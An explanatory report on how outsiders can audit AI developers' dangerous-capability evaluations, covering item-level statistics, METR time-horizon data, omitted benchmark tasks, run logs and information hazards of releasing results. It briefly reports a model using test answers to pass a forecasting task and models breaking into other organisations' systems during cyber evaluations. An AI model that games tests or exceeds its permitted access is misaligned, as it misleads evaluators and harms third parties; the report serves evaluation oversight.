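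On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry items were especially difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the items were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the writers' ratings may be wrong even for people. So if a developer argues that its model passed only the easy items, it should say whether "easy" is an expert's opinion or an estimate from other models' results.

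Repeated attempts show how consistently a model passes each item. On two sets of reasoning problems, a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent from one attempt to the next. On a dangerous task, a malicious user gains nothing by retrying if the model always passes the same half of the items and always fails the rest. But if the model has a 50% chance of passing any item on each attempt, a user who can recognise a good answer will soon get one for every item.

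### METR's public data

METR's work on time horizons is the best example of outsiders analysing item scores from dangerous capability testing. METR uses time horizons partly to assess the risk from AI systems that act autonomously. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, links to the raw data and analysis code.

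The data has a row for each attempt, with the task, the model and the score. It also gives the time the task takes a skilled person, and whether METR measured or estimated that time. The scores are final, after METR's checks for cheating. Most of the tasks are secret. In a note from March 2026, METR counted 34 of 228 with public instructions and solutions. METR also publishes descriptive data about the tasks. According to the post *How to game the METR plot*, this makes the measure easy to game.

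METR's formula closely resembles the two-parameter one:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

METR sets the difficulty of a task to the logarithm of t, the time the task takes a person, rather than estimating it from the models' results. The ability of a model is the logarithm of h, its 50% time horizon, so ability can be expressed in units of time, which are easy to understand. The slope, β, varies by model, not by item. The main drawback of this simple approach is that it assumes two tasks of the same length are equally hard for an AI model.

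An outside analyst dropped that assumption in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian version of item response theory that let each task be harder or easier than its length implied. The Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with the data. Difficulty varied widely among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

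The analysis confirmed METR's estimate of the recent trend. Time horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. But four growth curves fitted the data about equally well and gave very different forecasts. The time horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, but between mid-2028 and early 2032 with one form of accelerating growth.

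The analyst also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, were about ten times too long. This claim depends on which tasks the 80% refers to. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the analyst estimated a horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR had published a horizon of about 15 minutes.

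METR staff replied in the comments. They agreed that a randomly picked task was the right target, but said METR's curve was already close to it because METR fits the curve to every attempt on every task, without calculating an average difficulty for each length. The analyst then accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the analyst's were far shorter. Barry guessed that the results differed because the analyst had combined tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. The estimates are rough, and the analyst's model would have treated their errors as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

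The claim of a tenfold error is therefore doubtful. Still, the exchange required scores for each task, and both sides learned something about the method from it. The analyst had treated the human times as exact because the individual times seemed to be unavailable. In follow-up work, Korenblit, a data science student, found them in METR's public files and added a model of their errors.

Others have since used the data in different ways. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 26 AI systems and let the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, and this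 matters when extrapolating from early progress.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined the human times, using code written almost entirely by AI. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Including failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%, which is the direction that matters most for safety. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but it could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The public data was not enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the rest.

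### Modelling choices and a corrected error

METR found a fault in its own calculation early in 2026. Its software penalised steep curves, a technique known as regularisation, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. METR corrected this on 3 March. The 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, those of older models changed less, and 80% horizons generally rose. METR did not name the finder in its March note or on its results page, so the case is not evidence that publishing data leads outsiders to catch mistakes, though the public code made it possible for them to do so.

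In the same note, METR tried other reasonable formulas. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, the horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one, but they generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. The version that used the same slope for all models predicted held-out results best.

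One of METR's experiments shows how failures on easy items can distort an estimate of ability. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a very capable model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. An outsider who fits a curve like this should plot the curve alongside the actual pass rates before relying on the result.

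Researchers can also use scores by task to look for contamination. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic used METR's public files to look up 35 of the 46 task families in one task set from an earlier version of the test. In eleven families, the tasks had public solutions, and in another ten, the tasks were public but their solutions were not. The critic argued that models had probably seen some of this material in training, which would inflate their scores.

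METR tested the concern on its newer task set by leaving out the public tasks. Most 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, so a few items can change an estimate by hours, whatever the reason for the model's high scores on them. On one of these tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model was good at similar work elsewhere.

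### Where these methods break down

The small number of AI models tested is often the main constraint on these estimates. The two-parameter model has 120 item parameters for a 60-item test, but a developer may have run the test on only five or six AI models, so an analyst should give all items the same discrimination or take the difficulties from a larger study. METR had far more data than most developers publish and still succeeded with a single slope for all AI models, which is another reason to prefer simple formulas.

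Models are also less independent than students taking an exam. Many share training data, and some are successive versions of one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Of the 122 models in OpenEval's larger comparison, 27 were from the Qwen family. The researchers found that no single developer dominated the results, but they acknowledge that this did not establish independence. If most of the models in a matrix share a knowledge gap, an ordinary item can look extremely hard.

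A single ability score is misleading when the test covers several skills. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need help with both planning and fixing laboratory faults, and a model could be strong at one and weak at the other. Sorting items by subject may not solve this. OpenEval looked for the main dimensions in MMLU-Pro and found what seemed to be types of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation and recall, that cut across subjects. GPT-5 suggested the labels for these dimensions, and OpenEval describes the interpretations as exploratory.

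Items that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between models. In OpenEval's sample, this was true of 22 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, and at least 80% of models passed another 373. METR has the same problem with its longest tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, models had nearly exhausted the new set too. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. An aggregate score near 100% is enough to reveal this problem, but item data shows which tasks still distinguish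 between models.

None of this helps compare models from different developers unless the models take some of the same items. If three developers each published item scores from their own private tests, outsiders could not tell whether 40% on one test was better than 60% on another. METR's data is useful because one organisation ran a common set of tasks and named each task consistently. Developers could do something similar by adding a shared set of items to their own tests and running those items with the same tools, limits and number of attempts. Otherwise, an item might appear harder for one developer's model only because that developer gave the model less time.

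## Checking for missing or hand-picked items

Re-scoring and item statistics cover only the items a developer has released. A developer can also change an aggregate score by leaving items out, even if every remaining answer and grade is genuine.

Which items a developer would want to drop depends on what it is arguing. Suppose a model passes 20 of 40 tasks. A developer selling the model's abilities can raise the score from 50% to 57% by dropping five failures. A developer arguing that the model is safe can lower the score to 43% by dropping five successes. In a dangerous capability evaluation, an outsider should therefore look mainly for missing successes, which will usually be among the easier items.

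The checks are simple, and an outsider can do them in this order:

1. Compare the number of items in the results with the number in the test.
2. Find out which items are missing, or ask the developer to name them.
3. Read the developer's reason for leaving them out.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest scores the model could have had on the full test.
5. Look up how other models did on the missing items.

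Even the first check can fail if readers can't tell exactly how many items a test has. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes its main hacking test only as a set of "over 100" challenges. If a test is private, the developer may be the only source for its length. The same report mentions 350 virology questions from SecureBio, whereas OpenAI used 322 for Astra. The difference is probably harmless, since SecureBio's own description of its test also gives 322, but a reader with only the two model reports couldn't tell whether the test had been revised or 28 questions had been dropped.

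For the third check, the best reasons for omitting an item are ones the developer could have established before testing the model. For example, if the reference solution doesn't run in the developer's environment, the task is broken for every model. A time limit is a weaker reason, because run time depends on the model and a slow run might have succeeded with more time.

The fourth check counts all missing items first as failures and then as passes, as re-scoring does with refusals. If the full test has N items and the developer reports n of them with s passes, the full score lies between s/N and (s + N − n)/N.

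### OpenAI's 477 programming tasks

For a long time, OpenAI reported results on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark as one of several evaluations OpenAI used to track the risk from models acting autonomously. In the o3 report, OpenAI used it to assess whether models could speed up AI development. The company stated there that it used 477 tasks, which it had validated on its internal infrastructure.

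OpenAI disclosed more in a product announcement from the same month, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which names all 23 missing tasks in a footnote. The company said the tasks' solutions could not run on its infrastructure, and calculated that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

For example, a model that passes 334 of the 477 tasks scores 70.0%. Its score on all 500 tasks would be 66.8% (334 passes) if it failed all 23 missing ones and 71.4% (357 passes) if it passed them all. The published figure could therefore be up to 3.2 percentage points too high or 1.4 points too low.

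When a score is low, missing items can understate it by more than they can overstate it. A model that scores 10% on the 477 tasks would score between 9.5% and 14.1% on the full set, so the published figure could be about four points too low but only half a point too high. A few missing items therefore matter more when developers argue that a model lacks an ability, because they are usually reporting low scores.

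OpenAI's lower bound was the cautious figure for a product announcement, but a cautious safety assessment would use the upper bound. The o3 report gave neither bound. Its best result was 71%, from a version of o3 trained not to refuse requests, and the upper bound for that version is 72.3%. The difference hardly affects OpenAI's conclusion, which relied on the models' poor results in more open-ended tests. OpenAI also used the same 477 tasks for every model, so it could not have picked them to suit o3.

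A later score made it possible to check these bounds. OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the fault and would now report all 500 tasks. GPT-5 had scored 74.9% at its launch a month earlier, when OpenAI was still using 477. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, which is within the bounds of 71.5% and 76.1%. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 passed only about seven of the 23 restored tasks. Leaving them out had therefore made the model look more capable, whereas a developer hiding a dangerous ability would want it to look less capable. The estimate is rough, because two runs of the same test rarely give identical scores and OpenAI may also have changed its tools.

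The research group Epoch AI has shown how to carry out the fifth check. On its page about how it uses the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, the group explains that it leaves out 16 tasks, typically because they need network access or depend on incompatible software versions. It says this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It also checked public results from other people's runs. At least one run had solved 11 of the 16. GPT-5 mini's score on that public leaderboard would have been 59.8% without the 16 tasks, compared with 59.9% with them.

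That is much stronger evidence than the bounds, and it took no extra testing. Outsiders could do the same for OpenAI's 23 tasks. Epoch AI reviewed five leading submissions to the leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none had solved. A random sample of 23 tasks should include about four of those. OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, so the question is now mostly of historical interest, but the method works for any test with public per-item results.

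### Testing whether omissions look random

Suppose a developer leaves out three of 40 tasks, and an outsider finds that all three are among the ten easiest. The outsider could judge difficulty by how many other models pass each task or by an estimate from item response theory. There are 9,880 ways to choose three tasks from 40, and 120 ways to choose three from the ten easiest. If the developer had dropped tasks at random, the chance of this result would be 120/9,880, or about 1.2%.

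The test is weak when few items are missing. Even if tasks were left out at random, at least two of the three missing tasks would be among the ten easiest about 15% of the time, and a single missing task would be among them 25% of the time. The outsider also has to decide what would be suspicious before looking at the names, because someone who would have been just as suspicious of three very hard tasks, or three on one topic, is more likely to find a pattern by chance.

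A result of 1.2% makes random omission an unlikely explanation. It does not mean that the developer is 98.8% likely to have cheated, because technical faults are seldom random either. Of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks, seven come from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which supplies only 34 of the 500 tasks. A random draw of 23 tasks would typically include one or two from matplotlib, and would include seven or more less than once in a thousand times. The obvious explanation is that one software incompatibility broke several tasks from the same project. Similarly, three easy hacking tasks might all be missing because they come from one beginners' competition and need the same outdated server.

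A developer can answer the suspicion by running the reference solutions to the missing tasks and publishing the error logs. If the solutions fail too, the fault does not come from the model. An outsider can also compare the missing tasks with similar tasks the developer kept. If other tasks that need the same server ran normally, the developer's explanation is less convincing.

### Anthropic's subsets of Cybench

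The hacking test *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is well suited to these checks. Its 40 tasks are public and come from four competitions. Zhang, Perry and colleagues recorded the fastest human team's time on each task, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also wrote a solution script for every task and set up automatic checks that the scripts still work. Anyone who knows the name of a missing task can therefore find out how hard it was for people, and a developer can use its solution script to demonstrate a fault in the developer's own setup.

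Anthropic has repeatedly run only part of the test. The figures below are from its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The last column gives the bounds calculated with the formula.

| Model | Tasks run | Anthropic's reason | Published score | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, October 2025 | 37 | "implementation difficulties" | 76.5% (ten attempts per task) | 71–78% |
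| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | "infrastructural and timing constraints" | 82% (one attempt) | 80–82% |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | "infrastructural and timing constraints" | 90% (one attempt) | 83–91% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | "infrastructural constraints" | 100% (one attempt) | 88–100% |

Anthropic gave a count and a reason each time, but it did not name the missing tasks with any of these results, so outsiders cannot apply the chance test or look up how other models did on them. The bounds are reassuring about hidden capability because none of the four published scores can be more than about two points too low, and Mythos Preview's can't be too low at all.

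Comparing the models is harder because the set of tasks kept changing. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published new scores for three earlier models. It warned that these might not match the old scores because it had found correct submissions that its grader had marked wrong. According to *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes the chart, Opus 4.5's score rose from 82% to 89% and Sonnet 4.6's from 90% to 96%.

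The grading errors made the models look less capable than they were, but outsiders can't tell by how much. If Opus 4.5 had always failed four of its original 39 tasks, dropping those four would have raised its score to 91% without any change in grading. A table of the old and new results for each named task would separate the effect of the grading changes from the effect of dropping tasks. Cybench is already public, so releasing its task names wouldn't expose anything sensitive.

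Anthropic's wider set of hacking challenges has a simpler problem, which is that the counts don't match. The text of the Opus 4.5 card lists 15 web challenges, 22 cryptography challenges and four network challenges, but the chart captions give totals of 13, 18 and six. The Sonnet 4.6 card has the same numbers in its text, but its chart of network challenges gives a total of five. Anthropic may have reused an old description. Still, it calls the network challenges a key indicator of catastrophic risk, and readers cannot tell whether there were four, five or six. A list of challenge names, or of codes in place of names, would clear this up.

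### Gaps that item results can't reveal

A developer could publish every item of every test in its model report and still leave out results that matter, most basically by never mentioning an evaluation it ran. Readers know about some gaps in OpenAI's o3 report only because Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, disclosed them in an appendix. Apollo wrote that it was withholding detailed results on strategic deception because those tests were still private, and that it had failed to get any results for o3 on some sabotage tests.

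A dated list of planned evaluations would help if the developer deposited it with an outside body before testing began and later accounted for every entry. To find a test that was never on the list, someone would have to compare the list with the developer's computing records.

Discarded runs are harder to spot, because there are often good reasons to discard them. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Sonnet 4.6 had to build a forecasting model at least as accurate as an expert's. Two runs passed this threshold, but staff read the transcripts, found that the model had used the test answers in both, and ruled them invalid. The best remaining run fell just short, with an error of 5.70 compared with the expert's 5.3. Anthropic reported all this, and its decision looks right. But if it had deleted the two runs without comment, the remaining results would have looked complete.

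The remedy is a run log, in which the testing software gives every attempt a consecutive number as it starts. The log should include attempts that crashed, that staff stopped or that staff later ruled invalid, with the reason for each. A missing number would then need an explanation. Compiling the log afterwards is unreliable, even for a developer that tries to be thorough. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

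Developers can also choose among complete runs. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, and the developer runs the whole test five times and publishes only the lowest score, that score will average about 41%. The item results will be genuine, and neither re-grading nor a misfit statistic will show anything wrong. A company selling the model could instead publish the highest score, which would average about 59%.

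Evaluators can also change a score by choosing how many attempts to allow per item. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. In the o3 report, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported success within 12 attempts "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the most successful 12 of the 16, the method tends to raise the score, which is the cautious direction in a safety test. Apollo took the best of up to five attempts in its sabotage tests, but it had only one attempt for some models and tests, and it warned that its results were a lower bound.

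To prevent selective reporting, a developer can fix the number of attempts and the scoring rule in advance, then publish the outcome of every attempt. Outsiders can then calculate the score for any smaller number of attempts without picking favourable ones. If a model passes an item in c of n attempts, the chance that a random k of them include at least one pass is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one pass in 16 attempts, the chance for 12 random attempts is 75%, but hand-picking 12 that include the pass would raise it to 100%.

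Finally, a developer can edit the records, sometimes for a legitimate reason, as when Anthropic corrected its grading errors. Anthropic wrote in a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 that an improved search for cheating had found nine more illegitimate solutions on BrowseComp, a general test of web research. It marked the nine answers as incorrect without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. It re-checked only its best-scoring single-agent configuration. Without the changelog, readers of the corrected results could not have known that nine of them had once been passes.

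Developers should keep the original score next to the corrected one, with the date and the reason for the change. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the raw records on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a developer can publish one for a secret biological test too. But a hash can only reveal changes made after it is published. A developer that altered the records first would get a valid hash of the altered version. To rule that out, someone independent has to watch the test, repeat part of it, or compare a random sample of runs with the original logs, as a regulator might.

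## Judging whether release would help someone cause harm

Releasing more of the record lets outsiders check more of a developer's work, but someone planning an attack can read the same files. Whoever decides on a release has to estimate what each part would add to the information an attacker can already find.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is a special case in which the information is already public and the risk comes from drawing attention to it. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm for one that works. Singling out a few promising ones shortens that search, even if it reveals no new facts.

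The two hazards call for different precautions. If a model report contains the solution to an unpublished laboratory problem, the developer can redact the solution. If the report names the textbook technique that worries the developer most, redacting its details achieves nothing, because the name itself is the sensitive information.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe a historical attention hazard in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They also suggest that a piece of information is highly hazardous only if it adds a lot to what is already widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces, the hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. They add that the hazard depends on the likely attackers, because a few sophisticated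 ones would probably find an easy insight themselves, while many unsophisticated ones might never find it.

### What each field could give away

The text of an item can be hazardous even without an answer. A question about faulty laboratory work describes an experiment, and its author chooses a problem that people get stuck on. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, which introduces the Virology Capabilities Test, explains that the test's questions cover the points where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance, so a full set of such questions is a list of obstacles. Some refusal tests contain dangerous requests that look innocent, to see whether a model notices, and each of those requests is an example of a disguise. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes these datasets as dual use because other people could also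 train their own models on them.

The reference answer is usually more hazardous than the item text because it supplies the information a person would be missing. The grader's explanation needs the same protection because it can reveal the answer. In the bread test, the grader's note that 100 was outside the range 35–40 revealed the correct temperature.

A correct response is as hazardous as the reference answer, and readers can use the score to identify which responses are correct. Wrong responses are less useful to an attacker, unless the grader's correction appears beside them. Refusals are usually safe to publish if they don't repeat the request. A developer could release the text of every refusal and nothing else, which would let outsiders check that those failures were refusals.

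A transcript includes the response, the sources the model consulted, the approaches that failed and the commands that worked. In hacking tasks, the transcript can be far more dangerous than the item. An attacker learns nothing from the instruction to break into a web browser, but a log of how OpenAI's Astra did it would be useful to them until someone fixed the flaw.

A broad topic label such as "microbiology" is harmless, but a narrow one becomes an attention hazard if the scores beside it show that models are unusually capable or poorly guarded on that topic. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models refused 398 high-risk biology requests. Most models answered every request on one theme, and the researchers replaced that theme's name with a code.

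Publishing the number of attempts, the time limit and the list of tools used in elicitation would do little to help an attacker, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is directly useful to one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes between testing for dangerous capabilities and eliciting more of them, and warns that methods for the latter could be sensitive to share. But if a developer withholds everything about elicitation, outsiders can't check whether it was too weak, which is one of the most likely causes of an understated score.

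Knowing whether a model passed or failed an unidentified item gives an attacker almost no useful information. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* raises a different concern, that developers who learn they are falling behind rivals may sacrifice safety to catch up. They can learn this from aggregate scores, which developers already publish. Scores are more sensitive when safeguards were switched on during the test, because they then show which models will actually help with a dangerous task, as well as which are capable of helping.

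### Harmless fields that add up

The name of a model, the name of a step and a score may each be harmless, but together they show which model to ask for what. Suppose a harmful project has three steps, and three models give correct help at the following rates:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 30% | 80% | 22% |
| Model Q | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
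| Model R | 70% | 60% | 90% | 38% |
| Best model for each step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

If success at one step doesn't affect the next, someone who relies on model R has a 38% chance of completing the project, and someone who has seen the table has a 73% chance. A person who can recognise a good answer doesn't need the table, because asking all three models at every step would give them a 94% chance, assuming the models make independent mistakes. The table mainly helps people who can't tell good advice from bad, so it is most useful to novices.

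*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes real data of this kind. It tests AI agents on three tasks that correspond to steps on one possible route to harm. The tasks form a chain so that evaluators can estimate how far along the route a model could get. The paper gives the scores and refusal rates of eight named models on each task. On the most sensitive task, some models refused every attempt, while others refused few or none and outscored the average human expert.

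Liu and colleagues acknowledge the attention hazard. They left out the prompt for the most sensitive task and judge that the benefits of testing outweigh the remaining risk. They argue partly that the tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature. This argument fits two of the tasks better than the most sensitive one, for which they say no published protocol exists.

Marshall and colleagues' results in *BioTIER* suggest that combining models often adds little, because a single poorly guarded model will answer nearly every request. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 requests, and six models together answered 388. Combining models mattered more when they were better guarded, where using three instead of one raised the number of requests answered by 9.3%. The study counted any substantive answer, right or wrong, so its figures don't show whether combining models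 would produce better advice.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

AI companies have proposed their own way to sort this information, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and its members have an interest in how much they are expected to disclose. The brief, dated 18 March 2025, describes itself as preliminary and covers only biological evaluations. It has three tiers, and an asterisk marks categories that may change tier depending on the result:

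- **Public:** the research question, the scientific domain, an outline of the method, the background of human participants, the models tested\*, example tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\* and the study's limitations. For public benchmarks, this tier also includes the full methods and results.
- **Trusted networks,** such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers: full descriptions of the threat\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results\* and an outline of the elicitation methods\*.
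- **Private,** for those who need the information to act on it: specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data and private datasets.

A report should normally name the models it tested, but it should not draw undue attention to one that readily produces harmful information and has weak safeguards. Details of a weakness can be released to a wider access tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

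The Forum would publish a model's accuracy on a private test, share detailed analysis with trusted networks and keep the questions private. It has no separate category for item scores, which probably count as detailed analysis. But a table that lists passes and failures under codes that don't reveal the items' content would carry little of the risk that justifies keeping such analysis from the public.

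Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put the methods in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools.

In at least one respect, Forum members were less open at the time than the tiers recommend. The brief calls for one example question from each benchmark, redacted if necessary, but the spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues assessed, all by member companies, contained no example questions.

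### When withholding gives the result away

According to the Forum, some experts argue that developers should be more open in every category when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check such a claim, and if the ability is absent, there is less to leak. But if a model has crossed a threshold, its developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

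The need for outside checking is the more convincing reason. There is less to leak only if the evaluator was right. If the grader marked some correct answers as wrong, as with the Fahrenheit answer in the bread test, a developer could publish them believing they were harmless mistakes. An expert should therefore read even the failed responses before release.

If the decision to withhold details depends on the result, readers can also learn something about the result from the fact that its details are withheld. Suppose one result in five is worrying. If a developer withholds the details of only those results, readers can tell that every withheld result is worrying. If it also withholds half of the harmless results for unrelated reasons, the withheld results are the 20% that are worrying and another 40% that are harmless, so readers can infer only a one-in-three chance that any given withheld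 result is worrying.

Attackers look for signs that information is valuable. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a late, public argument about whether to release something draws attention to it.

How much readers can learn from a gap in the results depends on what else the developer has said. Readers already knew from Astra's "Critical" rating that its cyber results were worrying, so they learned little more from the missing details. Narrow gaps are riskier, because if a test has five published topics and the results name only four, anyone can work out which one the developer is worried about.

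Developers can avoid this by deciding which fields to release before they run the test, and applying the same rule to every topic and every result. But a rule safe enough for the worst result will hide a lot of harmless data. Using one rule for every result also conflicts with the proposal to be more open about claims of inability. A developer can ease that conflict by always publishing the same basic fields and showing the extra evidence to outside reviewers in confidence.

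Developers sometimes keep tests secret for reasons other than danger. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) says that the full dataset for VirBench, a test for AI agents that work with virus data, is withheld to keep it out of AI training data. If many developers keep tests secret for that reason, an attacker learns less from any one refusal to publish.

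### What biology and cyber tests release

Makers of biology tests often publish overall results and restrict the items. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 107 evaluations, of which 61 are legitimate research tasks and 46 conceal a hazard. The public can download one example of each kind. The other 105 are available only under restricted access, which the researchers call accepted practice in biosecurity. They publish refusal rates for 16 combinations of model and agent software, and charts that break the test down by subject, type of organism and biosafety level.

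LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post by one of the companies behind the test, also links to "interactive trajectories" (transcripts) on a website. Anyone who publishes transcripts from a restricted test has to make sure the transcripts don't repeat the test's items.

Marshall and colleagues give BioTIER to developers for testing and offer their data on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. Their paper nevertheless includes a score matrix for refusals, with a row for each model and a column for each of the 398 high-risk requests, showing whether the model usually refused. The matrix doesn't include the text of the requests. Developers still use the test even though its items are restricted, and it appears, for instance, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

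*BioDisclose* (2026), another biology safety test, has more detailed access rules. It keeps unredacted high-risk prompts and the full text of the most severe responses out of public repositories. Applicants must explain their purpose, institutional affiliation and how they will handle the data, and promise not to pass on restricted material. They may receive only the part they need.

SecureBio limited the hazard of the Virology Capabilities Test by leaving out a small amount of material that it judged excessively hazardous and keeping to standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. As a result, the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", and a high score is only indirect evidence about the most dangerous methods. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three further biology tests as non-public, but SecureBio has put all its model evaluation scores on a public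 dashboard, which covers nine AI companies and more than three years.

Cyber tests, such as Cybench, are more often public. The hacking competitions that supply its tasks exist partly to teach hacking skills, and participants commonly post their solutions online. Defenders can also fix a known software flaw, often within days or weeks, whereas developing a vaccine takes far longer. The main harm from publishing these tasks is therefore to the test itself.

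But some cyber evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, keep tasks secret. And the argument for openness doesn't extend to new flaws that a model finds in real software. A developer should hold back transcripts that reveal such flaws at least until the software's makers have released a fix and users have had time to install it.

### Redacting one item

Suppose mayonnaise were dangerous, and a test included this item: "A cook pours 200 ml of sunflower oil into one egg yolk all at once and whisks for two minutes. The mixture stays thin and separates. What went wrong, and how can the cook rescue it?"

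The obvious redaction is to black out "sunflower oil" and "egg yolk". That fails, because anyone who cooks can guess the recipe from the whisking, the quantity and the way the mixture separates. A safer version has to remove those clues from every field:

| Field | Full record | Redacted record |
|---|---|---|
| Item text | As above | A preparation fails during mixing. What went wrong, and how can the worker rescue it? |
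| Reference answer | The oil went in too fast. Whisk the mixture slowly into a fresh egg yolk. | One cause and one remedy, both required for a pass |
| Response | The oil went in too fast. Whisk the mixture slowly into a spoonful of mustard. | Withheld; two sentences, not a refusal |
| Grader's reason | Cause correct. Remedy does not use a fresh yolk. | Cause correct, remedy incorrect |
| Topic label | Emulsified sauces | Troubleshooting |
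| Settings | Exact model version; web search; three attempts | Unchanged |
| Score | 0 | 0 |

Before release, the developer can ask a specialist or a capable AI model to reconstruct the original record from the redacted one. The tester should also have everything else the developer plans to publish, since another item might reveal what was redacted.

An outsider can still use the redacted record to count the failure, rule out a refusal and see that the model identified the cause. But they can't see that the response was graded incorrectly. The model should have passed, because mustard can also rescue split mayonnaise. A developer that publishes only redacted records should therefore have an independent expert regrade the full responses.

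### The case for caution and the case for release

Caution can make sense even when information is already public. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues that each new citation of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find. One example is the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Specialists already knew such work was possible, but most other people did not until news articles explained the implications. Esvelt deliberately omitted citations from a paragraph on other public hazards. A single well-meaning scientist can also publish something that nobody can take back. Lewis and colleagues similarly advise caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually has worse consequences than overestimating it.

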